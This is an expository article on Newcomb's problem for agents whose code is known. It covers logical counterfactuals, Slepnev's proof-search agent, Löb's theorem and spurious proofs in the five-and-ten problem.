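# Provable Conditional Payoffs and Logical Counterfactuals in Newcomb's Problem

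## Newcomb's problem for an agent whose code is known

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. A person chooses to take one box or two, and the money in the boxes depends on which choice a predictor expected. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published an analysis in 1969. Philosophers still disagree about the right choice.

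A later version replaces the person with a computer program. The predictor has read the program's code, and the program can read it too. Since the code determines which option the program takes, a claim like "if I took the other option, I would get that much" assumes something logically impossible. Claims about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output are called logical counterfactuals. The program must still compare its options, and one proposal is that it should prove, as theorems of arithmetic, what each option pays.

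### Two boxes, two arguments

An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all this but not the forecast, and wants as much money as possible.

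| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Benford (2010), who published several papers with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken only box B: "why fight a God-like being?" Nozick found that people split almost evenly, and that many on each side thought the other side was being foolish. After Martin Gardner wrote about the problem in *Scientific American*, readers who sent letters favoured one box by five to two, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 percent chose both boxes and 31 percent chose one.

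The argument for taking one box treats the choice as evidence. Evidential decision theory rates an action by its expected payoff given that one takes it. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever way people choose. Then one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. If the predictor's accuracy is p, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p) dollars, so one-boxing is worth more whenever p exceeds 0.5005.

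Causal decision theory favors taking both boxes because it counts only what an action brings about. The predictor has already left, so nothing the agent does now can put money into box B or take it out. Let q be the probability that box B is full. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing 1,000,000q + 1,000, so two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever q is. Two-boxing therefore *dominates*, meaning it is better in every state the world might be in. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has seen inside box B and can signal which choice is better. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent can follow the advice without looking at the signal.

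One-boxers reply that they end up richer than two-boxers. Schwarz gives the standard answer that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket did not make them richer. On this view, the one-boxers faced a box that was already full and passed up an extra $1,000.

Evidential and causal decision theorists accept the same table of payoffs and both maximise an expected value, but they interpret "if" differently. Evidential theorists consider what an action would indicate, while causal theorists consider what it would change. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker made this difference explicit in a 1972 letter, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes. He proposed replacing the probability of a forecast *given* an action with the probability of a conditional: if the agent were to take one box,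 the forecast would have been one-boxing. Because the action does not cause the forecast, the probability of that conditional is just the probability of the forecast, and the calculation favours taking both boxes. Neither interpretation is easy to apply when the agent is a program that can read its own code.

### Agent and world as programs

Vladimir Slepnev's post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) strips the problem down to two deterministic programs. One is the agent, A(), which takes no inputs and returns 1 for one-boxing or 2 for two-boxing. The other is the *world program*, U(), which also takes no inputs. It computes the payoff in dollars and calls the agent along the way. With small changes of notation, Newcomb's problem becomes:

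```
def U():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0   # first call: the prediction
    if A() == 1:                         # second call: the choice
        return box_b
    return box_b + box_a
```

The first call represents a predictor who runs the agent's code to work out what the agent will do. The second call is the agent's actual choice. A deterministic program without inputs returns the same thing every time, so the two calls always agree and the predictor never errs. If A() returns 1, then U() returns 1,000,000; if A() returns 2, then U() returns 1,000. No program A() can produce the other two payoffs in the table, $0 and $1,001,000.

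Causal decision theorists do not accept that the old dispute is over, even though only two payoffs remain and one is a thousand times the other. Howard Sobel, whose reply is endorsed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that the problem keeps its character when the prediction is certain to be accurate. On his view, someone who one-boxes is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both boxes. In the program, this claim requires supposing that the second call returns 2 while the first returns 1. Whether that supposition makes sense is a question about logical counterfactuals.

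U() has no variable that the agent sets and on which the payoff depends, though one would expect a decision problem to have one. Vladimir_Nesov (2010) points out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that one can paste the whole code of A() into the two places where U() calls it, which leaves a single program with no inputs and no part that could be called a control variable. Its output follows from its code as 7,336 follows from 6,288 + 1,048. The agent, which is part of this program, must still make that output as large as possible.

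A() can have access to the code, because a standard programming technique called quining lets a program contain a full description of itself. But A() can't find out what the world pays by running U(), because U() would call A(), which would run U() again, and the computation would never end.

A better idea is to replace both calls to A() with the same constant. U() returns 1,000,000 if the constant is 1 and 1,000 if it is 2, so the agent should output 1. When a commenter asked what Slepnev's more elaborate method added to this shortcut, Slepnev answered "Admittedly, not much", at least for worlds where every call to the agent is explicit.

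The shortcut fails when one of the calls is hidden. Vladimir_Nesov considers a world in which the predictor, instead of running A(), runs its own program, here called P(), which always returns the same answer as A() but computes it differently. The first call in U() is now P(), and only the second is A(). Suppose the agent replaces A() with constants and leaves P() alone. If P() returns 1, the constants 1 and 2 give $1,000,000 and $1,001,000; if P() returns 2, they give $0 and $1,000. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either case, which is the dominance argument again. An agent that decides this way returns 2, so P() also returns 2, and the payoff is $1,000.

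Someone convinced by the causal argument will see no mistake here, since the forecast was finished before the agent began. Vladimir_Nesov takes the case to show that an agent should not infer its influence from where the world program mentions it. The agreement between P() and A() is a mathematical fact about two pieces of code that the agent has to infer, which is the main reason to bring in proofs.

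### One output and two options

Suppose that A() in fact returns 1. Then "A() returns 2" is false in the same way as "6,288 + 1,048 = 7,337". A different coin toss or a different upbringing would not have made it true. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) makes the point in terms of possible worlds, stating that if a function has a certain output on a certain input, there is no possible world in which it has another. The theory it proposes tells an agent to ask which output of its decision function would be best. Philosophers call a counterfactual whose if-part is impossible a *counterpossible*, and every "if I chose otherwise" of a deterministic program is one.

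In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask what it could mean to say that a deterministic program "could have taken" several actions when it will select exactly one. Comparing those actions requires describing an environment in which the program, a deterministic part of that environment, does something it does not actually do.

The evidential "if" fails here because it leads to division by zero. The probability of a payoff given an action is the probability of both together, divided by the probability of the action. An agent that has worked out that it will one-box gives two-boxing probability zero, so the calculation for two-boxing ends in 0/0, as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows. Keeping the agent uncertain about what it will do avoids this, but Soares and Fallenstein find that remedy unsatisfying because the comparison would then depend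 on ignorance deliberately built into the agent.

The usual reading of the causal "if" does no better. In Stalnaker's account, "if P were true, Q would be true" holds when Q is true in the nearest possible world where P is true. There is no possible world where A() returns 2, and the account counts a counterfactual as true in such cases. So "if A() had returned 2, the payoff would have been $1,000" and "if A() had returned 2, the payoff would have been $5" are both true, and an agent can't use them to choose.

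Yudkowsky and Soares show that the agent does not escape the difficulty by asking what would happen if a different program were making the decision, instead of what would happen if its own program had a different output. The new question supposes something possible, since people can install different programs, but the predictor forecasts the program that is actually there. If the agent imagines another program choosing and leaves the forecast unchanged, it breaks the link between forecast and choice that the problem depends on. To keep the link, it must imagine the predictor forecasting as if the actual program behaved like the other one, which again requires the impossible supposition that the actual program has a different output.

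An agent can still reason usefully about its own options. Mathematicians work out the consequences of a conjecture and of its negation before anyone knows which of the two is impossible, without their reasoning becoming nonsense. An agent that has not finished deciding is in a similar position with respect to its own output. Vladimir_Nesov notes that the agent has one advantage over the mathematician, because it can make either sentence about its action true by acting, even though it usually cannot infer which one is true.

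### The logic the agent needs

A *conditional payoff claim* is a sentence of the form A()=a → U()=u, meaning "if the agent's program outputs a, the world program outputs u". The arrow is the *material conditional*, the "if … then" of mathematics, which is weaker than the "if" of ordinary speech. φ → ψ is false only when φ is true and ψ is false, so it is true whenever φ is false. For example, if A() returns 1, then A()=2 → U()=1,000 and A()=2 → U()=5 are both true.

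We therefore can't use truth to distinguish sensible claims about the unchosen action from silly ones, but we can sometimes use proof. We can prove A()=2 → U()=1,000 by reading the code of U() and following what happens when both calls return 2, without using the code of A(). The code of U() gives no similar way to derive the $5. Slepnev's agent relies on this difference when it searches for proofs of conditional payoff claims and takes the action with the highest payoff it has found.

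The *principle of explosion* threatens the difference, because it allows any sentence to be derived from a contradiction. Given φ, one may infer "φ or ψ" for any ψ; if φ is also false, ψ must hold. For instance, A()=1 and A()=2 together imply that U() returns a billion. This gives a second way to prove a conditional payoff claim, one that ignores the world program. A theory that proves A()≠2 also proves A()=2 → U()=u for every number u. These proofs are valid, but finding the wrong one can lead an agent to make the wrong choice.

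The theory is usually *Peano Arithmetic*, or PA, the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms for zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. It also has the principle of induction, by which a property holds of all numbers if it holds of zero and passes from each number to the next. PA proves, for example, that 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336. It can also prove statements about programs, because numbers can encode a program's code and the complete record of a run. The statement "A() returns 1" then becomes a sentence about numbers. Whenever a program halts with some output, PA can prove that it does by going through the run step by step.

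If A() halts and returns 1, PA proves A()=1 and therefore A()≠2. PA then also proves every conditional claim about the payoff of two-boxing, including the claim that it pays a billion. An agent that reasons in PA has no guarantee that it won't find those proofs before it acts.

A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, and *sound* if everything it proves about numbers is true. Soundness is the stronger property, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. PA is sound, so if PA proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and the agent returns 1, the payoff is $1,000,000. Soundness guarantees nothing useful about the action the agent does not take, because a conditional with a false if-part is true regardless of its then-part.

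Logicians write □φ for "φ has a proof", here a proof in PA. Since a number can encode a proof as well, □φ is another sentence of arithmetic, roughly "some number encodes a proof of φ", and PA can reason about it. The *provability box* makes it possible to keep a fact apart from the provability of that fact. For example, □(A()=2 → U()=1,000) is a statement about which proofs exist, and it holds whatever the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three rules for the box, due to the logician Martin Löb:

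- If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- PA proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
- PA proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

Every instance of □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") is true because PA is sound. However, PA does not prove every instance, so this is not a fourth rule on the list. Two theorems establish the extent of this limitation.

*Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, the older of the two, states that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, such as PA, cannot prove its own consistency. If ⊥ stands for a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then PA does not prove ¬□⊥, the sentence "0 = 1 has no proof". A stronger theory can prove that PA is consistent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the theorem does not stop mathematicians from establishing this by other means. The theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent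 but not sound, namely PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" added. If this enlarged theory led to a contradiction, PA could refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, contradicting the theorem.

An inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that even one sentence has no proof in PA would show that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it never proves of any sentence that the sentence has no proof in PA. An agent that has proved both sensible payoff claims for Newcomb's problem therefore cannot prove in PA that a rival claim, such as A()=2 → U()=5, has no proof.

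*Löb's theorem*, published in 1955, covers the remaining cases of the missing rule. If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. The theorem also has a version inside PA, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it can prove anyway. Gödel's theorem is the special case where φ is 0 = 1. In that case, □φ → φ amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which PA could prove only if it could prove 0 = 1.

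Löb's theorem can make a program that acts on proofs about itself choose an action without comparing payoffs. Suppose A() searches the proofs of PA in order and returns 1 as soon as it finds a proof that A() returns 1. PA can prove that if "A() returns 1" has a proof, then A() returns 1. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that A() returns 1, so the program finds the proof and returns 1. If every 1 in the code is replaced with 2, the same reasoning shows that the program returns 2. In both cases, the program acts on a proof that exists because the program would act on it.

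An agent facing Newcomb's problem needs proofs that depend on what the boxes pay, but the theory it reasons in also proves every claim about the action it does not take. The problem is to determine which claims about unchosen actions should guide the choice and how an agent can obtain them.

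## How an agent can prove what each choice pays

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev describes an agent that searches for the proofs itself. It goes through every formal proof up to a fixed length, notes each conditional payoff claim it finds, and takes the action with the highest payoff. In outline:

```
def A():
    best_action, best_payoff = DEFAULT, -infinity
    for s in all strings of at most L symbols:
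        if s is a valid PA proof of a claim "A()=a → U()=u":
            if u > best_payoff:
                best_action, best_payoff = a, u
    return best_action
```

A() never runs U() or itself. It only checks whether each string of at most L symbols is a valid proof. There are finitely many such strings and each check takes finite time, so A() always halts, even though the claims it tries to prove are about A() and U(). If it finds no proof of such a claim, it returns a default action.

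Slepnev claims credit only for this formalisation and traces the idea to three other people. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) that an agent should choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation" it implements, including the output of every simulation of that computation. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) started what became *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in which an agent chooses its program's output according to what logically follows from the program having that output. Dai left working out these consequences to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Slepnev's agent replaces with proof search. Vladimir_Nesov contributed the idea of "ambient control", in which the agent infers how the world depends on its decision instead of being given that dependence as part of the problem.

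### Deriving the two payoffs

To prove a conditional, one assumes its if-part and derives its then-part. The table shows this for both actions in Newcomb's problem, following the world program from top to bottom.

| Line of U() | Assume A()=1 | Assume A()=2 |
|---|---|---|
| Put $1,000 in box A | box_a = 1,000 | box_a = 1,000 |
| Fill box B if the first call returns 1 | The call returns 1, so box_b = 1,000,000 | The call returns 2, so box_b = 0 |
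| Pay out box B alone if the second call returns 1 | The call returns 1, so U() returns 1,000,000 | The call returns 2, so U() continues |
| Otherwise pay out both boxes | Not reached | U() returns 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 |
| Claim proved | A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 | A()=2 → U()=1,000 |

A complete proof in PA follows the same steps but is longer, because it has to express the programs and their runs as numbers.

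None of these steps depends on the code of A(), because the proof uses the assumption "A() returns 1" instead of working through that code. The steps would be the same if A() were a one-line program that always returns 2. The real A() is a very long search through proofs, and a proof that had to follow that search would be far too long for the agent to find.

Once the agent has found both claims, it compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1. Both calls in the world program then return 1, and the payoff is $1,000,000. The agent needed the claim about two-boxing for the comparison, even though the if-part of that claim is false.

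### Why the search finds one payoff per action

As the previous section showed, PA also proves every other claim about what two-boxing pays, because it proves A()≠2. The agent is safe only if these proofs are too long for it to find or finding them would not change its choice.

Suppose that L is large enough for the two proofs in the table and that PA is consistent. Then the agent cannot return 2. It has already proved that one-boxing pays at least $1,000,000, so to return 2 it would have to prove that two-boxing pays at least that much too. But if A() returned 2, U() would return 1,000, and PA could prove both facts by going through the two runs step by step. Those facts would contradict the claim about two-boxing, so PA would be inconsistent. By the same reasoning, any claim the agent acts on is true, because acting makes the claim's if-part true.

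A commenter under Slepnev's post spelled out a second argument, which concerns the action the agent does not take. Suppose the search finds both A()=2 → U()=5 and A()=2 → U()=1,000.

1. U() has only one output, so the two claims together imply A()≠2.
2. By the principle of explosion, A()≠2 implies A()=2 → U()=1,000,000,000.
3. The agent finds this claim too. A billion is more than one-boxing pays, so the agent returns 2.
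4. PA can then prove A()=2 by going through the run, but it has already proved A()≠2, so PA is inconsistent.

If PA is consistent, the agent does not find the rival claim. It sees one payoff for each action, and each action appears to lead to a possible world. Vladimir_Nesov suggests that this is why there appear to be alternative possibilities. For an agent that one-boxes, "U() returns 1,000" is as contradictory as a false sum, but the agent can't derive the contradiction.

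Step 3 requires the proof from step 2 to fit within the length limit, L. That proof consists of the proofs of both claims about two-boxing plus a few extra lines. If the sensible proof has m symbols, the rival proof has n and the extra lines have c, the argument works when m + n + c ≤ L. It therefore rules out rival proofs of up to L − m − c symbols. For example, if L is 1,000,000 and m + c is 2,000, the agent finds no rival proof of 998,000 symbols or fewer.

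The argument doesn't cover rival proofs in the last 2,000 symbols below the limit, but these can't lead to the wrong choice here. The agent has also found the sensible proof about one-boxing, so it returns 1, as the first argument shows. One participant in the discussion under *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) writes that, with a large enough limit, the sensible proofs "kill" the others.

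Both arguments therefore depend on the sensible proofs being short enough to find. Even in a simple problem, they can be too long. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes a world program with a long calculation in one branch. The calculation lengthens the sensible proof about that branch, while a misleading proof about the other action can be short because it doesn't need the calculation. An agent that stops too early, or acts on the first proof it finds, may rely on a spurious conditional, which is provable only because its if-part is provably false.

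### Why the agent cannot use this argument

If the agent could follow the same reasoning, it would undermine its own choice. It would see that it has found both sensible claims and conclude that there are no others. It would then infer that it will return 1, so A()≠2. From this it could prove that two-boxing pays a billion, and it would two-box.

The reasoning fails where the agent concludes that there are no other claims to find. We reached that conclusion by assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. As far as the agent can prove, the rest of the search might still find a higher payoff for two-boxing.

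Because the search is finite, PA can also establish its result without assuming consistency, by checking every string. That proof is far too long for the agent to find, because even a two-symbol alphabet gives 2^L strings of length L, so a record of the whole search is much longer than L.

If PA is consistent, it also has no proof of A()≠2 that ends even a few lines below the limit. The agent would extend such a proof to "two-boxing pays a billion" and return 2, which would make PA inconsistent. Unlike the agent, an observer who assumes that PA is consistent can use the short argument above to prove that the agent one-boxes.

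The agent loses this protection if its theory contains an axiom that it maximises its payoff. One commenter under Slepnev's post proposed such an axiom: if A()=a → U()=u and A()=b → U()=v, and u > v, then A()≠b. The two sensible claims then give A()≠2. Because A()=2 is now false, A()=2 → U()=1,000,000,000 is true, and comparing that claim with A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 gives A()≠1. The agent must return 1 or 2, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent.

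Slepnev's agent also maximises, and PA can prove facts about its code. But the code compares only the claims the agent has proved, while the proposed axiom compares all true claims, including the worthless ones about the action not taken. Another commenter replied that the rule connecting arguments to actions should stay outside the theory in which the agent looks for arguments.

### Recognising a differently written copy

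Proof search becomes more useful when the predictor runs P(), the program from the previous section that is equivalent to A() but written differently. An agent that only replaces A() with a constant fails in this case. Assuming A()=1 is not enough either, because the contents of box B depend on P().

Slepnev's agent can prove what each choice pays by first proving P()=A(). The assumption A()=1 then gives P()=1, so box B is full and U() returns 1,000,000. The assumption A()=2 gives P()=2, so box B is empty and U() returns 1,000. These are the same two claims as before, but proving them takes one extra step.

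The proof that P()=A() has to compare the two programs without running them, since running either one takes too long. This may be easy if P() is A() with the variables renamed or the instructions rearranged. If the programmer has disguised P() thoroughly, the shortest proof may exceed the length limit. The agent then has no sensible claim about what either action pays, even though the predictor is still perfectly accurate.

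The agent does not have to locate its own code in the world program. Vladimir_Nesov notes that both calls could be to programs other than the one the agent knows as itself, provided it can prove all three equivalent. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, count this as an advantage of proof search, because a proof of the outcome also identifies the agent's place in its environment. The related program does not have to be a full copy. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives the example of a subroutine that returns only the first bit of the agent's output. A proof in PA can use any such relation that PA can prove.

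As an alternative to proof search, a participant in the discussion under *A model of UDT without proof limits* suggested turning the world program into a function U'(a) that takes the agent's action as its input, and then trying each action. The reply was that there are many ways to write such a function. One version ignores a and repeats the original program. Another replaces one copy of the agent with a but leaves in place a second copy that someone has slightly altered. All of them agree with U() when a is the agent's actual output, so comparing them with U() does not show which one correctly describes the other action. Proof search gives the agent a way to work this out from the code.

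### A Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs

The same method applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). In the version Soares and Fallenstein use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players play once and cannot communicate.

Let both players run A(), and let U() be the first player's payoff. If A() returns C, both cooperate, so A()=C → U()=2. If it returns D, both defect, so A()=D → U()=1. The agent finds proofs of both implications and cooperates. It does not use the other player's payoff.

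Causal decision theory recommends defecting. If the other player cooperates with probability p regardless of the first player's choice, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defecting is better by 1 for every p. This calculation includes the cases where one player cooperates and the other defects, which cannot happen when both run the same deterministic program.

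In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the agent instead goes through the payoffs from best to worst and checks, for each action, whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff. PA doesn't prove that either action leads to 3, but it does prove that C leads to 2, so the agent cooperates without considering the lower payoffs. This agent must be able to tell when no proof of any length exists, which requires an oracle that no ordinary program can replace.

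A simpler way to make identical programs cooperate is to have each one compare the other's code with its own and cooperate if they match exactly. However, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that two people may write such a program differently, and their programs will then defect against each other. Slepnev had already proposed a more flexible approach in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), where each program looks for a proof that both return the same value and cooperates if it finds one. Those programs act on a single kind of theorem. The later agent compares payoffs, so the same code can also handle Newcomb's problem.

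This result depends on the symmetry of the game. In the comments on *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Slepnev writes that even slightly different payoffs for the two players seem to break the solution. Each player must then predict the other's choice instead of relying on the two choices being equal. To prove what a payoff-maximising opponent will do, a player must prove that the opponent will not find a better claim, which again requires assuming consistency.

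### What the method requires

Slepnev's agent can do well in general only if the payoff depends on what it returns, and not on how it computes its answer. One commenter compared this to a world that reads a number the agent has written on paper but does not analyse the handwriting. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor fills the boxes according to the agent's choice alone. A world program that inspects the agent's code or measures its running time may not meet it. Such a program could detect Slepnev's algorithm and pay it nothing for either action, and no agent can do well in every world of that kind.

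The agent also needs to prove an exact payoff. In the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), Slepnev describes a choice between $5 and $10, with an extra $1 for either action if anyone ever proves that PA is inconsistent. Taking the $10 is clearly better, but PA cannot prove exactly what either action pays because it cannot rule out the extra dollar.

One reply was to let the agent compare ranges, $5 or $6 against $10 or $11. Another commenter gave an example where this is not enough. The first action pays $5, plus $6 if anyone proves P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The second pays $10, plus $5 if anyone proves that the conjecture is false. Someone who expects a proof of the conjecture would prefer the first action, for $11 instead of $10, even though the ranges, $5 or $11 against $10 or $15, seem to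 favour the second. To make that choice, the agent needs, besides proofs, probabilities for mathematical statements.

The method works only for the agent's own options. If the agent applies it to another program, B(), and proves that B() does not return 2, it can then prove that B() would earn a billion by returning 2. If the agent proved this about its own option, it would take that action and so contradict the proof, but B() does not act on what the agent proves. Slepnev warns that an agent that reasons about another this way "will fail miserably".

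The search is infeasible even for the agent's own options. Slepnev estimated in the discussion of *AI cooperation in practice* that those earlier programs would need a proof of about 10,000 symbols, which means trying about 2^10,000 candidates, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Another participant roughly estimated that a home computer could search proofs of up to about 50 symbols, a worldwide network of computers about 100, and a computer the size of the universe perhaps 500.

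Slepnev calls the method "completely impractical" but does not intend it as a practical design. In *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev asks what the correct decision is, "never mind the reasoning cost". Soares and Fallenstein likewise treat their version as a definition of the best choice. Slepnev suggests a more practical agent that accepts proofs from outside, for instance by reading books on game theory, instead of searching for them. Checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one, but whoever selects the proofs could influence what the agent does, even if every proof is valid.

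## How a valid proof can lead to the wrong choice

The *five-and-ten problem* is about as easy as a decision can be. An agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the code of the world program, which pays out whatever the agent takes:

```
def U():
    if A() == 5:
        return 5
    if A() == 10:
        return 10
```

PA proves A()=5 → U()=5 and A()=10 → U()=10 from these few lines. Slepnev's agent takes the $10 if its limit on proof length is high enough. An agent that searches for proofs slightly differently can prove A()=10 → U()=0 and take the $5, even though its reasoning contains no errors.

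### A proof that the agent takes the $5

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives the agent a *provability oracle*, an imagined device that reports correctly whether a given sentence has a proof. For each action, the agent runs through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and asks whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff. It records the first payoff for which the answer is yes, then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. For the five-and-ten problem, such an agent might look like this:

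```
def A():
    for u in [5, 0, 10]:
        if PA proves "A()=5 → U()=u":
            payoff_5 = u
            break
    for u in [0, 5, 10]:
        if PA proves "A()=10 → U()=u":
            payoff_10 = u
            break
    return 5 if payoff_5 > payoff_10 else 10
```

The oracle accepts 0 as the payoff for the $10 note, although one would expect it to reject 0 and 5 and accept 10. The table shows this using Benson-Tilsen's derivation, with small changes of notation. Every line is a theorem of PA, and the stars mark the lines that depend on the search order.

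| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A()=5 → U()=5 | The code of U() |
| 2 | □(A()=5 → U()=5) | Line 1 has a proof |
| 3* | The agent records 5 for the $5 note | It asks about this payoff first |
| 4 | □(A()=5) → □(A()≠10) | A() has only one output |
| 5 | □(A()=5) → □(A()=10 → U()=0) | The principle of explosion |
| 6* | □(A()=5) → the agent records 0 for the $10 note | It asks about this payoff first |
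| 7 | □(A()=5) → A()=5 | 5 is more than 0 |
| 8 | A()=5 | Löb's theorem |

Since PA is sound, the agent does take the $5, and its run matches the derivation. PA proves A()=5, so it also proves A()≠10 and therefore A()=10 → U()=0. The oracle therefore answers yes when the agent asks about a payoff of 0, and the agent records that payoff and stops asking. If it had also asked about a payoff of 10, the oracle would have answered yes again.

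Lines 4 to 7 work out what would happen if PA proved that the agent takes the $5, without assuming that it does. Line 7 is the hypothesis that Löb's theorem needs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that this hypothesis concerns what PA can prove about itself, not what people believe about PA from outside. PA can prove it here because the agent would respond to a proof of A()=5 by making A()=5 true.

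*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* gives a simpler version of the trap. Someone must choose between a cup of coffee, worth 1, and a disaster, worth −100, and adopts the rule "if I can prove that I will choose the disaster, I choose it; otherwise I have coffee". By Löb's theorem, this person chooses the disaster. The example makes it obvious that proving one will do something is no reason to do it. The five-and-ten agent follows the same rule, though nobody wrote it down, because a proof that it takes the $5 is enough to make the $10 look worthless.

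The derivation carries over to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the first payoff the agent tries to prove is $1,000 for two-boxing and $0 for one-boxing. It can prove from the world program's code that two-boxing pays $1,000. If PA proved that the agent two-boxes, it would also prove that one-boxing pays $0, and the agent would record that payoff and two-box. By Löb's theorem, the agent does two-box, and it gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. A programmer could easily list $0 first, because it is one of the two payoffs for one-boxing in the original table.

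### What the agent must know about its search

The starred lines are the steps from "there is a proof" to "the agent acts on it". Line 6 holds because 0 is the first payoff on the list for the $10 note. If 10 came first, the oracle would answer yes immediately and the agent would never ask about 0.

Line 3 holds because 5 comes first in the list for the $5 note. If 0 came first, PA could establish line 3 only by proving that A()=5 → U()=0 is unprovable, and PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable.

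The same argument does not show that the agent above takes the $10. If PA proved A()=10, it would also prove A()=5 → U()=0, which would make the $5 look worthless. But the agent records 5 for the $5 note before it reaches 0, so the argument fails at that step. The two arguments can never both work for the same agent, because PA would then prove both A()=5 and A()=10, which contradict each other.

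Moving 0 to the front of both lists reverses the result. The argument for the $10 now works, because the agent would record 0 for the $5 note and at least 0 for the $10 note, and its code breaks ties in favour of the $10. The agent makes the right choice, but the payoff of 0 it has recorded for the $5 note is as worthless a claim as the one that led it to the wrong choice before.

The asymmetry has to come from the agent's code, as Demski explains in the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), by abramdemski and Garrabrant. It can be obvious, or it can lie in the order in which a theorem prover searches for proofs. When a program acts on the proofs it finds, the order of the search can affect which theorems are true. People who build theorem provers usually think of the proofs as a fixed collection to search through and don't consider this effect.

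*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the starred lines on the grounds that an agent that stops at the first suitable proof cannot show that no contrary proof comes earlier. An agent that looks only for one particular sentence avoids this difficulty, but the post calls such an agent too contrived to be interesting. The objection holds for many ordinary programs, whose search order may be too complicated for them to reason about. It does not apply to the agent with the oracle, which compares payoffs for both actions and can prove the starred lines because its lists are short and fixed. Benson-Tilsen finds the result worrying because the agent fails by knowing too much about how it searches.

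### Agents with a fallback

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that looks more cautious. It searches for a fixed time for a proof that taking the $5 pays x and taking the $10 pays y, where x is greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

Let P be the sentence "A()=5 → U()=5, and A()=10 → U()=0". If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5. The first half of P is then true because the payoff is 5, and the second half is true because A()=10 is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P. Contrary proofs earlier in the search don't affect the argument, since this agent never acts on a proof that the $10 is better.

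The usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof, but this agent has limited time. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded version, following Critch. Let φ(k) be a sentence about a program that searches proofs of up to k symbols. Suppose PA proves that, for every k above some threshold, φ(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then for every large enough k, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. Applied to P, this means that the agent takes the $5 if its search is long enough to find the proof, and the $10 otherwise.

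A longer proof search protects Slepnev's agent but leads Demski and Garrabrant's agent to the wrong choice. Their agent considers only payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, so a proof that the $10 note pays a billion cannot make it switch back to the $10. A single proof in favour of the $5 is enough for it to take the $5, even though PA also proves many other statements about the $10 note, including the correct one.

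One commenter on *Decision Theory* argued that this was not a failure, because the code never computes a maximum and so does only what it was written to do. Demski replied that a design should do well, and that someone who had not heard of spurious proofs might write this one by accident. He added that something like it "was seriously proposed at some point".

Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013), calls an agent of this type a *meliorizer*. It keeps to a fallback option unless it can prove that something else is better. This is a more modest aim than maximising, which is often out of reach because a realistic agent can rarely prove that an action is the best available, but the problem still arises for meliorizers.

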